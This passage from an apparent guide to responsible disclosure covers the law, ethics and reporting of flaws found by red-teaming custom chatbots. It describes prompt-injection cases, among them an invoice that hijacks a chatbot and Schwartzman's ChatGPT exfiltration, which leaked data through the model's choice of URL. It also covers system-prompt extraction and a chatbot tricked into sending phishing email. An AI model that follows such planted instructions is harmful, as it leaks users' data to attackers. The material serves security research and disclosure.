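The first legal risk comes from the platform's terms of service, which are a contract. If a researcher breaks them, the operator can close their account or sue. OpenAI's terms have long barred users from bypassing its protective measures and from extracting output automatically, and research on prompt leakage can easily involve both.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse parts that are open. Anyone can talk to a public chatbot, and it is unclear whether a model's refusal to reveal its instructions legally closes them off. Testing the download flaw that Shen and colleagues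 found is riskier, because OpenAI's servers blocked users from accessing the files directly and the attack got around that block.

In May 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make systems safer. The department can withdraw the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or companies, which can sue under the federal act if their losses meet its threshold. The policy also covers only security flaws, so someone testing whether a tax chatbot gives worse advice to women may fall outside it. In 2026, CyberScoop described the policy as a model that HackerOne was trying to extend to AI research, which suggests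 that it was still in place and still did not clearly cover such tests.

Copyright law adds a further risk, because section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In October 2024, the Librarian renewed an exemption for security research but refused a new one for research on bias and other undesirable behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles, such as account suspensions, came from companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them. The refusal was more a finding that the researchers had sought the wrong remedy than that their research is illegal. HackerOne still listed the AI exemption among its recommendations in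 guidance it dates to January 2026, and the next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found that they regulate developers, not researchers. None contains a safe harbour for security research done with an AI model's help. A Michigan bill would have large developers treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. The bill would impose no duty on testers, but it could encourage developers to block requests that resemble an attack, including requests from testers.

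### Legal exposure in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter. A person commits an offence by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if their motives are good. A researcher who extracts the accountant's spreadsheet therefore risks prosecution, while one who reads her own dummy file under a bug bounty's rules has a good argument that she was authorised.

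Campaigners have sought reform of the UK's cybercrime law since January 2020, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly. The government promised a statutory defence in December 2025 and announced its plans in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reported that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and about 300 people hold that accreditation. They would have to do the testing personally and stop as soon as they identified a flaw.

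On those terms, the defence would not protect chatbot research, because talking to a chatbot is not scanning. Even if it did, the researcher with the dummy files would have to stop as soon as she suspected that the workspace was shared, before she had the code that proves it. Operators routinely want such proof before they act.

The plans may still change. When the government launched its National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December 2026, it repeated the promise of a legal defence for companies that test organisations' security. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan did not specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. For now, testers depend on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. One researcher who had entered a criminal's network told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider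 the public interest.

### What a safe harbour promises

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and to take no legal action over it. Because American and British computer-crime laws both depend on authorisation, a clear promise can change a tester's legal position. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws also distinguish authorised from unauthorised access, so the promise may help the company show that a test was not a data breach it has to report.

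HackerOne sets three standards for a good safe harbour. It should apply by default, without the researcher having to accept terms when submitting a report. The organisation should not be the only judge of whether the research was in good faith. Once the protection applies, the organisation should not be able to withdraw it.

Anthropic runs its bug bounty on HackerOne but does not meet the second standard. It promises not to sue testers who acted in good faith "in our sole determination", although it says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its guidelines. Those guidelines require testers to comply with all applicable laws, so testers working in a legal grey area, who most need this protection, could lose it.

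Many safe harbours were written for conventional software, and it is not always clear whether they cover attempts to manipulate a model. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research, which covers tests for unintended output and attempts to get past a model's safety rules. Organisations must opt in to it, whereas the older safe harbour for security research is on by default for new programmes. Under the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the organisation agrees not to sue or report the researcher, and grants a limited exemption from its terms of service.

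OpenAI's 2024 rules extend its safe harbour to research on model behaviour, although its bug bounty does not pay for that research. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's safety bounty follows the security programme's rules, with some additions. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models but invites people to report jailbreaks by email. It does not specify whether its promise not to sue covers the work behind such a report. Anthropic also has a model safety bounty, but testers must apply to join it and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

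These promises may not prevent account suspension. Anthropic's promise covers legal action but does not mention suspension. HackerOne's exemption from the terms of service should protect accounts, but an automated abuse filter may suspend one before anyone reads the tester's report. The tester could also lose the chat history that proves the flaw. Using a separate account for testing and keeping notes outside it limits the damage.

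Third parties are a bigger problem for custom chatbots than for most software. HackerOne's AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Even if OpenAI promises not to sue, the accountant, her clients and the company behind the appointment system still can. Organisations that adopt HackerOne's terms commit to supporting researchers against third-party claims over authorised research, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. This support is useful, but it doesn't make researchers immune from those claims. GitHub offers more concrete protection. Before it passes the substance of a report to an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and obtains the third party's commitment not to take legal action. An operator could do the same before forwarding a report to a builder.

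### The proposals behind today's terms

Much of this follows from a 2024 paper by Longpre and co-authors, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They assessed the policies of seven leading AI developers. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, says companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

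The paper asked companies to make a legal commitment not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted disclosure rules, and a technical commitment to protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies might reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so the paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for people, or that companies could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a related proposal for Congress to write a safe harbour for research on generative AI into law.

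Longpre and a larger group widened the earlier proposal in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, since a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who cannot find out where to send a report. They called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. HackerOne cites the paper as one of the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour.

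Companies have so far adopted the legal half of the 2024 proposal more readily than the technical half. None of the safe harbours described above lets an outside body vouch for a tester. This is understandable, because a company can easily promise not to sue, but to protect testers' accounts it must let some people keep doing what its abuse filters are meant to stop.

### Testing strangers' chatbots

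A tester who attacks only their own chatbots harms nobody but cannot learn how common a flaw is. Those chatbots contain only what the tester put in them, so testing them could not have shown that some builders paste API keys into system prompts, or that about half of the leaking prompts forbade disclosure. An operator would also find it much harder to dismiss 1,064 leaks from 1,200 chatbots that real people built than to dismiss one leaking test chatbot as badly configured.

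It is unclear whether the studies that took this route had permission. Yang and colleagues state that their measurements complied with each platform's terms of service, but they sent their requests automatically, and OpenAI's bug bounty rules prohibit testers from accessing data belonging to others. The fact that a public chatbot answers anyone who asks is a reasonable defence for obtaining a system prompt, but a weak one for obtaining a file that the platform was supposed to protect.

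The precautions also differed. Yu and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publication, deleted every prompt and file they had extracted, and removed identifying details from their examples. The experts made their repeated attacks on test chatbots based on OpenAI's own image-making GPT, not on outside builders' chatbots. In the wider test, however, the researchers took prompts or files from builders who did not know about it, and they do not list contacting those builders among their safeguards.

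Yang and colleagues gave more notice, reporting the leaks to all six operators and writing to the builders whose contact details they could find. They wrote to the builders only after the extraction, so the builders had not consented to it. Shen and colleagues' count of copyright notices was more intrusive, because two people had to read through hundreds of strangers' PDFs. A study that tries to measure more of the harm from a leak needs somebody to read more of the leaked material.

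### Whether deletion and anonymity are enough

Suppose the accountant learns that a university team extracted her fee spreadsheet, deleted its copy and never named her. She is better off than if a competitor had taken it, but the team still read her clients' fees without asking, and she has to take the deletion on trust. If nobody told her about the leak, the spreadsheet is still in the chatbot for the next person to find, and the team has deleted evidence that could have warned her.

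Asking every builder for consent first would make the measured leakage rate too low, because some would remove their files before the test and those who agreed would probably be more careful than average. US federal rules for research on people let an ethics board waive consent when the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and participants receive relevant information afterwards where appropriate. These rules may not formally apply to a study of chatbots, but they are a useful test of whether to proceed without consent.

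A study that extracts only system prompts and then warns the builders comes reasonably close to meeting this standard. A study that downloads whole files usually does not, because the files may concern clients, employees or patients who cannot protect themselves and whom the researchers cannot reach. Deletion and anonymity reduce the risk in both cases, but warning the builders does more to answer their objection. Researchers should therefore keep a secure list of affected chatbots until they have sent the warnings, even if they delete the extracted text at once.

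They can also collect less data by testing fewer chatbots. Estimating a leakage rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, takes a random sample of about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*² chatbots. For a rate near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, that is about 385. A sample of 10,000, like Wei and colleagues', narrows the margin to about 0.6 points, but the extra precision matters little when different definitions of a leak change the rate by much more than that. Rare contents need a larger sample. At the rate Yang and colleagues found, 385 chatbots would include only about five with exposed access secrets, too few for a reliable estimate.

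Researchers could also stop each test at OpenAI's standard opening sentence so that they never see the builder's own words, but they would then count some replies that reveal only that sentence.

An operator could do better than any of these studies because it already holds the prompts and files. It could test a random sample of chatbots automatically, compare the replies with the originals, and publish the rate of leaks without showing anyone's data to an outsider. It could also warn every affected builder through their account. But the public would then depend on the operator to publish a number that makes it look bad, unless the operator let an independent team design the test and report the result.

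## Deciding whether a finding counts and who should receive it

If a stranger gets the accountant's fee spreadsheet out of her tax chatbot, the model may have quoted the file when asked, or the platform may have allowed a download that it should have blocked. Or everything may have worked as designed, and the accountant uploaded a file she should have kept off the platform. The finder needs to know which of these happened before deciding who to report it to, because different people can fix each one, and operators accept reports about only some of these faults.

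### Locating the fault

The most reliable way to find the cause is to change one thing at a time, using the finder's own chatbots and accounts. The finder can settle most cases by asking four questions in this order.

1. Did data or an action get past a barrier that the platform's own software should enforce? This has happened if one account can read another's file, or if a user can download a file that only its builder may download. The fault is in the operator's code, even if the attack began with a conversation, and the report belongs with the operator's security programme.
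2. Would an outside service accept the same request from anyone? Suppose the appointment system returns a client's bookings to any program that supplies the client's name. The chatbot merely passes the request along, so the company that runs the appointment system has to fix the fault. The action's definition often shows whether the service asks for proof of identity, so the finder need not send it forged requests.
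3. Does the problem go away when the builder changes the instructions, files or connections? If a builder has pasted an API key into a system prompt, the builder has to remove the key and cancel it, and should hear about the leak first.
4. Does a plain chatbot with nothing unusual in it behave the same way? Then the cause is probably the model, and the right recipient depends on who could get hurt. If a third party's text turned the model against a user, the operator's safety programme may take the report. If a user talked the model into breaking its rules in their own conversation, operators usually prefer a feedback form.

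Some findings involve more than one fault. With the booby-trapped invoice, the model follows a stranger's instructions and the platform then lets the data out. The operator is responsible for both faults, but its engineers can block the data's route out more easily than they can make the model immune to such instructions, so the report should start with the route.

When a chatbot is connected to other tools, the builder's share of the responsibility for a flaw is easy to miss. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarises the work of Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher who earned over $50,000 in bounties by testing customer-service chatbots. Some of those chatbots would email a transcript on request without properly checking who was asking. By forging a customer's address, De Ceukelaire got a chatbot to send a phishing message from the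 company's real support address to a target he chose. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have sent that email if nothing checked the sender. The report should therefore go to the company that deployed the chatbot, or to whoever supplied its email feature, because the model's developer could do little about the flaw.

### What each operator's programme accepts

The OpenAI conditions in this table come mainly from OpenAI's March 2026 announcement of its Safety Bug Bounty. The Google conditions come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, which describes the rules of October 2025.

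| Programme | What it accepts | What it excludes or redirects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Access to features, data or functions beyond a user's permissions | The content of prompts and replies, unless it has a directly verifiable security impact (wording from about 2024) |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent into a harmful action or a leak of sensitive data, at least 50% of the time; other agent actions with plausible and material harm; leaks of OpenAI's own proprietary information; ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
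| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Changes to a victim's account or data; leaks of sensitive data without the user's approval; lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment; unauthorised use of server features | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems, which Google wants to receive through feedback tools in the product |
| Anthropic's programme on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | Adversarial testing of models; jailbreak reports go to an email address |

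OpenAI's safety programme is written for agents, meaning AI products that act on a user's behalf, so a custom chatbot may not qualify. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the rules extend to connectors and other ChatGPT tools that act for the user or read data as the user. A GPT linked to the freelancer's cloud storage seems to fit that description, but one with only instructions and files fits it less well.

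A chatbot that its own builder designed to steal data is hard to classify under the bounty programme, because the attacker has not hijacked anyone else's agent. The finder would have to rely on the programme's broader wording, which covers other harmful agent actions and, case by case, flaws that offer a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy. For a single malicious chatbot, a takedown request is quicker than a bounty report. A report makes more sense if the platform's vetting or approval requests failed in a way that would let others do the same.

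An attack that fails OpenAI's 50% condition can still be dangerous. Suppose a planted instruction works one time in ten, and an attacker puts it in 20 emails that the same agent reads. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. OpenAI presumably set the threshold because engineers struggle to test a repair for a fault they can rarely reproduce. A finder whose attack falls below 50% in repeated trials may still have a valid security report if the data left by a route that the platform should have closed.

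The choice of programme also affects the reward. The maximum for a safety report is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a critical vulnerability in ChatGPT can earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases. This gives finders a reason to describe model behaviour as a security hole, but doing so rarely helps, because OpenAI's two teams sort the reports together and can move them between programmes. For the same reason, a finder who picks the wrong programme by honest mistake should lose little. OpenAI's published contact file also lists an email address for anyone who does not want to use Bugcrowd, the company that hosts both programmes.

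Google seems to judge a report by its effect rather than its technique. This would explain why one of its lists excludes prompt injection while the other accepts changes to a victim's account, which an attacker might well make through prompt injection. A report headed "prompt injection in a Gem" is likely to be rejected, while one that shows a stranger's document deleting a user's files describes something on the accepted list. Gemini's apps are in Google's top tier, where a report of such an attack can earn up to $20,000 and one of sensitive data theft up to $15,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* confirms that prompt injections are out of scope as a category.

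Google says it draws the line so narrowly because a valid bug is harder to define when people configure and operate these systems in ordinary language (*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). Outputs also vary with context, so a product team may be unable to reproduce what the finder saw. In 2025, Google moved AI from its abuse-report programme to a separate one, partly to make the scope clearer (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

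Microsoft takes reports about its Copilot products through its Security Response Center. Its first AI bounty, opened for Bing in October 2023, covered disclosure of the chatbot's internal workings and prompts. In December 2025, Microsoft made all its online services eligible for rewards by default, including for critical flaws in third-party code. That could help people who report flaws in custom chatbots, because the faulty component often belongs to someone else.

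Finders should check the rules on the day they file, because a saved copy may be out of date. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google's separate open-source programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in October 2026 because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

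The rules above do not settle whether the most common finding, an extracted system prompt, counts. OpenAI's safety programme accepts leaks only of OpenAI's own proprietary information, so it does not list a builder's system prompt. Google (2023) was more explicit in its earlier criteria, accepting an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information. These rules reflect a disagreement about what builders are entitled to expect.

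Those who say system prompt leakage is not a vulnerability can cite OWASP's advice that a system prompt should not be treated as a secret. On this view, a leak bypasses no real safeguard, because the text was protected only by an instruction telling the model not to reveal it. OWASP also advises against using the prompt as a security control, so a rule such as "only managers may see salaries" is unsafe if only the prompt enforces it.

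An older copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes security vulnerabilities from abuse risks. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature, and the operator can only add protections against its exploitation at scale. Prompt leakage looks more like an abuse risk, because a model has to read its instructions to follow them. Treating every leaking chatbot as worth a report would also be impractical, because about nine in ten leak and a single finder with a script could submit more reports than a triage team could handle.

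The opposing argument is that a builder could reasonably think the system prompt is private, because the platform hides it from users. OWASP writes for developers, but these platforms recruit people who have never developed software. About half of the leaked system prompts that Yang and colleagues extracted told the chatbot not to disclose them, which suggests that many builders expected this instruction to work.

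Builders also cannot do much about leakage, but an operator might be able to. Yang and colleagues designed a defence that adds a "soft prompt", a short series of numerical vectors tuned in advance, after the builder's defensive instruction. The vectors go into the model in place of words and keep its attention on the defensive instruction when an attacker's request would otherwise draw it away. In the researchers' tests, the defence protected prompts about as well as the strongest earlier defences and left the chatbots over 33% more usable on average. Using it requires access to the model's internals, which a builder never has. An operator such as Poe, which offers other companies' models, may not have it either.

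Leaks can also lead to more serious breaches. Yang and colleagues point to a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI tool for programmers, in which attackers could use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected web tool and steal configuration files. OWASP's supporters could cite the case too, because the leaked prompt helped the attacker but the web tool's poor protection made the theft possible. OWASP still includes system prompt leakage on its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models.

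The operators' replies to Yang and colleagues are the best evidence of how this argument works in practice. All six acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave some form of bounty recognition, while OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent assigned no formal severity.

Yang and colleagues interpret the four unrated replies as recognition of the risk. This is generous, at least for OpenAI. They cite a sentence from OpenAI's public bounty policy that describes model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". But that sentence was in the policy well before the study, as a reason to send such issues elsewhere. The two medium ratings are also hard to interpret, because an operator might rate a leak of its own defence rules as more serious than the loss of a builder's wording.

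Two professional triage teams have classified prompt leakage as a vulnerability, so it is reasonable to report. The urgency of the report should depend on what the prompt contains. If leaked prompts contain only their builders' own wording, the leak is still a flaw, but it warrants one report about the platform rather than a separate report for each chatbot. If a prompt contains a working key, the leak also gives access to whatever the key unlocks, and the builder needs to know the same day. An operator that tells builders their instructions are private has much weaker grounds for rejecting a report that they leak.

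### A ChatGPT data leak that three bodies turned away

Scope rules can also fail a finder whose evidence is much stronger than a leaked prompt. In *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024), Gregory Schwartzman of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology described a way to steal personal details from users of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then the main models in ChatGPT. The attack needed no outside tools or connected apps. The victim only had to paste in a long piece of text, such as computer code, without noticing the instructions hidden inside it.

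ChatGPT could open web addresses, and OpenAI had foreseen that an attacker might ask it to put a user's details in one. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT open an address only if that exact address already appeared in the user's message. Schwartzman realised that ChatGPT's choice of address could still reveal information. If the hidden text supplied a separate address for each age group, whoever ran the website could learn the victim's age group from which address ChatGPT opened, even though none of the addresses contained anything private.

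A more elaborate version sent a postal code one digit at a time. ChatGPT would open at most ten addresses per message, which limited the theft to ten characters. The attack was slow enough that an alert user might have stopped it. ChatGPT displayed a small notice after opening an address, but by then the data had already been sent. ChatGPT's new memory feature made the attack worse, because one planted instruction could make ChatGPT remember a detail whenever the user mentioned it, and another could collect the detail weeks later.

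Schwartzman recorded videos of both versions and reported the flaw to three bodies:

- OpenAI's programme on Bugcrowd marked the report "not applicable".
- MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, found the report very interesting but said it could not issue a number because ChatGPT is a web application that customers do not control.
- Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which receives reports of software flaws in Japan, said it could not act because of OpenAI's terms of use. As Schwartzman summarises the reply, those terms make the user solely responsible for what goes into ChatGPT and what comes out.

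He then published, citing the severity of the leak, the number of people exposed, and OpenAI's ability to stop it by temporarily blocking ChatGPT from opening addresses that users supplied.

Schwartzman does not report why Bugcrowd's reviewers rejected the flaw. The rules at the time excluded problems with the content of prompts and replies unless they had a directly verifiable security impact, and a reviewer may have thought the flaw was only a model following instructions in pasted text. But the videos showed personal data reaching an outside server, which is hard to describe as just a content problem. The rejection looks like a mistake, or a sign that the rules did not properly cover an attack that worked through the model.

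IPA's reason is even weaker. Terms of use can leave someone to bear a loss even if they cannot repair the fault that caused it. The victim had not written the hidden instructions, and only OpenAI could change which addresses ChatGPT opened.

OpenAI's 2026 safety programme is a much closer fit for this report, because it lists third-party prompt injection and the leaking of a user's sensitive information. Schwartzman would still have had to show that the attack worked at least half the time, and his paper gives no success rate. He might also have had to argue that ordinary ChatGPT with web access counts as an agentic product.

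### Whether a flaw in a hosted service can get a CVE

MITRE's refusal followed the catalogue's rules and did not reflect how serious the flaw was. The CVE system developed around software that customers install and update themselves. The rules in force in early 2024 barred numbering authorities, the organisations licensed to issue CVE numbers, from assigning one to a flaw in a service that they did not own and that customers did not control. In practice, only the operator could have issued the number Schwartzman wanted.

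That practice was already loosening. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to take any action. A year later, it assigned one to EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers use a planted email to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Under new CVE rules that took effect in August 2024, numbering authorities are not to accept or refuse a flaw solely because of the type of technology, and the examples include cloud services and AI. Prompt leakage can also receive a CVE number. Yang and colleagues cite CVE-2024-5184, a flaw that let attackers get around an email assistant's controls and make it reveal its system prompt.

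OpenAI is now a numbering authority itself, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*. Its *CVE assignment policy* covers technical vulnerabilities that come to light outside its standard internal security processes and are reasonably capable of compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes. The policy excludes unsafe model behaviour and content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, but its wording does not exclude hosted products.

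There is therefore a reasonable case for assigning a number to a flaw that lets one account read another's files. Schwartzman's attack would be harder to classify, since it compromised confidentiality, but by manipulating the model. A finder who wants a number should ask the operator for one in the report, and should not let a refusal delay the repair.

### Twelve places to send a report

Anyone turned away by one channel can try others, but they handle reports differently. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases of AI failures. Three let the reporter remain anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

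| System | Systems it covers | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | Google's | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content-report form | OpenAI's | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | No | No | Yes |
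| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Any | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | Any | No | Yes | No |
| OECD's incident monitor | Any | No | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's content-report form has none of the three features. OpenAI's bounty rules have directed people with model safety issues to a separate form, so a finder whose report is out of scope for a bounty may have the least say over what happens next. Anyone who wants a reply or a publication date should keep a copy of the report and consider also sending it to another body.

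The forms also ask for very different things. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven fields and MITRE ATLAS's has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version and how the finder reached it, such as through the website or another company's product, yet most forms ask only for the model's name. For a custom chatbot, the finder should add the chatbot's own name and address, because the same model may behave differently in another chatbot. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to set priorities.

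The survey covers what the forms offer, but not how well recipients keep their promises. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. To address this, they developed FLARE-AI, a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. Several of the organisations in the survey helped develop it, and some have agreed to receive its reports. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the form leads to faster repairs.

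### When to bring in a coordinator

A coordinator is an organisation that contacts the affected companies on a finder's behalf and helps them agree on what to do. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon, is the most useful one for custom chatbots because it accepts reports of vulnerabilities in anyone's systems. It generally expects the finder to have tried to contact the responsible company first.

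CERT/CC is most useful when a flaw affects several operators, since they need to hear about it together and may not talk to one another. It can also help if an operator ignores or rejects a report while users' data is still exposed. Schwartzman was in this position after Bugcrowd's reply, but he does not mention trying CERT/CC. It can also help a finder reach the company behind an obscure outside service, or stay anonymous if the testing was legally risky. CERT/CC cannot force a company to fix a flaw, but it may be harder to dismiss than an unknown researcher.

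A form for security vulnerabilities is the wrong place to report a chatbot that invents tax deductions. If the bad advice has already cost somebody money, the AI Incident Database will record the case, but that will not get the chatbot fixed. Submitting the operator's feedback form and messaging the builder are more likely to do that.

Researchers in China have fewer options, which matters because four of the six platforms that Yang and colleagues tested are Chinese. Rules in force since September 2021 bar people there from giving unpublished details of a flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's provider. A researcher in Hangzhou can therefore report a flaw in GPTs to OpenAI, but sending the same report to CERT/CC could break the law.

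## Writing a report the operator can reproduce

The reviewer who opens a report has probably never seen the chatbot it describes. They will try to reproduce the flaw, and may well close the report if they can't. The finder therefore has to record anything that could make the reviewer's attempt differ from their own. Custom chatbots have many such details, because the operator's model, the builder's settings and the user's account can all change the result.

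### What to put in the report

Take a researcher who has tried the booby-trapped invoice on a tax chatbot she built herself, using a made-up income and the web address of a server she runs. Her report could look like this:

| Item | What she writes | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact name in the model menu | Another model may resist the attack |
| Access route | The website, in a desktop browser | The app, the website and the developer interface may have different safeguards |
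| Date and time | 3 December 2026, 14:05 to 15:40 UTC | Engineers can find the exchange in their records, and can tell which updates came later |
| Region | Britain | Features and legal duties differ between countries |
| Account type | Paid personal account, outside any workspace | Plans come with different tools and settings |
| Chatbot configuration | Its name and address, the system prompt, web search on, code execution off, no actions | One switch may decide whether the data has a route out |
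| Steps | Each click and message in order, with the invoice attached | The reviewer can repeat them without guessing |
| Attempts and successes | 15 successes in 20 new conversations | The reviewer knows how many tries to allow |
| Data reached | The made-up income arrived at her server | A chatbot may claim to have sent data when it has not |
| Who is harmed | Any user who uploads a stranger's invoice | The operator can judge how urgent the repair is |
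| Suggested repair | Block web requests to addresses that come from an uploaded file | The report reaches the right engineers sooner |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the reporter's region because local laws differ, and some wanted to know the country so that they could meet their duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Developers also wanted a better way to identify the session than a typed description, such as an automatically generated link that would lead them to the exchange itself. A finder can supply the conversation's identifier or a sharing link, although anyone who obtains a sharing link may be able to read the conversation.

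She should also describe what ought to have happened, for instance that the platform should have asked the user before contacting the address. Otherwise, a reviewer may mistake the behaviour for a feature. The suggested repair matters least, because an outsider rarely knows the cause. Academic researchers similarly told Longpre and colleagues that users of a closed system often cannot answer questions about whether training data or a system prompt caused a flaw. She can still include a guess if she labels it as one.

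Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that careful reports do well. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) describes 53 bug reports sent to open-source maintainers. AI had found the bugs through fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Each report gave the version, the affected component, the smallest input that triggered the bug, the commands to run and the error trace. The submitters first reran every case on the latest version, and they disclosed the AI's part in the work. Maintainers accepted 37 reports and rejected two, and the other 14 had no definitive verdict. The study had no comparison group of less careful reports, so the template may not be the reason for the high acceptance rate.

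One of the two rejected reports described a failure that appeared only when the testers had switched on sanitizers, which are debugging tools that watch how a program uses memory. A finder makes the same mistake by demonstrating an attack through a developer interface when users can reach the chatbot only through the website.

### Reproducing something that happens only sometimes

A conventional program usually does the same thing given the same input and state, so if a reviewer cannot repeat a fault, the report has probably left out a condition. A language model normally picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same malicious invoice can hijack the chatbot on one attempt and fail on the next. To reproduce such a flaw, the reviewer has to measure how often the attack succeeds.

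The report should say how many times the reviewer should try the attack. If an attack works with probability *p*, the reviewer needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) attempts, rounded up, for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. That is 5 attempts for an attack that works half the time and 29 for one that works a tenth of the time. A reviewer who tries the less reliable attack only three times has a 73% chance of missing it.

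A finder needs to see an attack work more than once to meet the 50% condition in OpenAI's safety bounty, but OpenAI did not specify a number of attempts when it announced the programme. An attack with a true success rate of 45% could still succeed in seven out of ten attempts by luck.

A confidence interval shows how far luck could have moved the result. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of attempts. With *n* attempts, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

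(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unreliable when *p* is near 0 or 1. For ten successes in ten attempts, it gives a rate of 100% with no uncertainty, whereas Wilson's gives about 72% to 100%.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Establishes a rate of at least 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
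| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% | No |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% | Yes |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | No |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% | Yes |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Yes |

As a rule of thumb, the successes must exceed half the attempts by about the square root of the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, that means 10 plus about 4.5, or 15 successes after rounding up. OpenAI may well accept weaker evidence, since its reviewers can run the attack themselves. But their results also depend on luck. If an attack works 60% of the time and reviewers try it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed four times or fewer. A finder who has documented 20 attempts can better dispute such a result.

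The arithmetic is valid only if the attempts are independent and the finder has counted all of them. Each attempt should start in a new conversation with memory off, because an early success may otherwise make later ones more likely. The finder should decide the number of attempts beforehand, because stopping after a lucky run inflates the rate. Reporting only the best of ten wordings also inflates it, unless the finder retests that wording from scratch.

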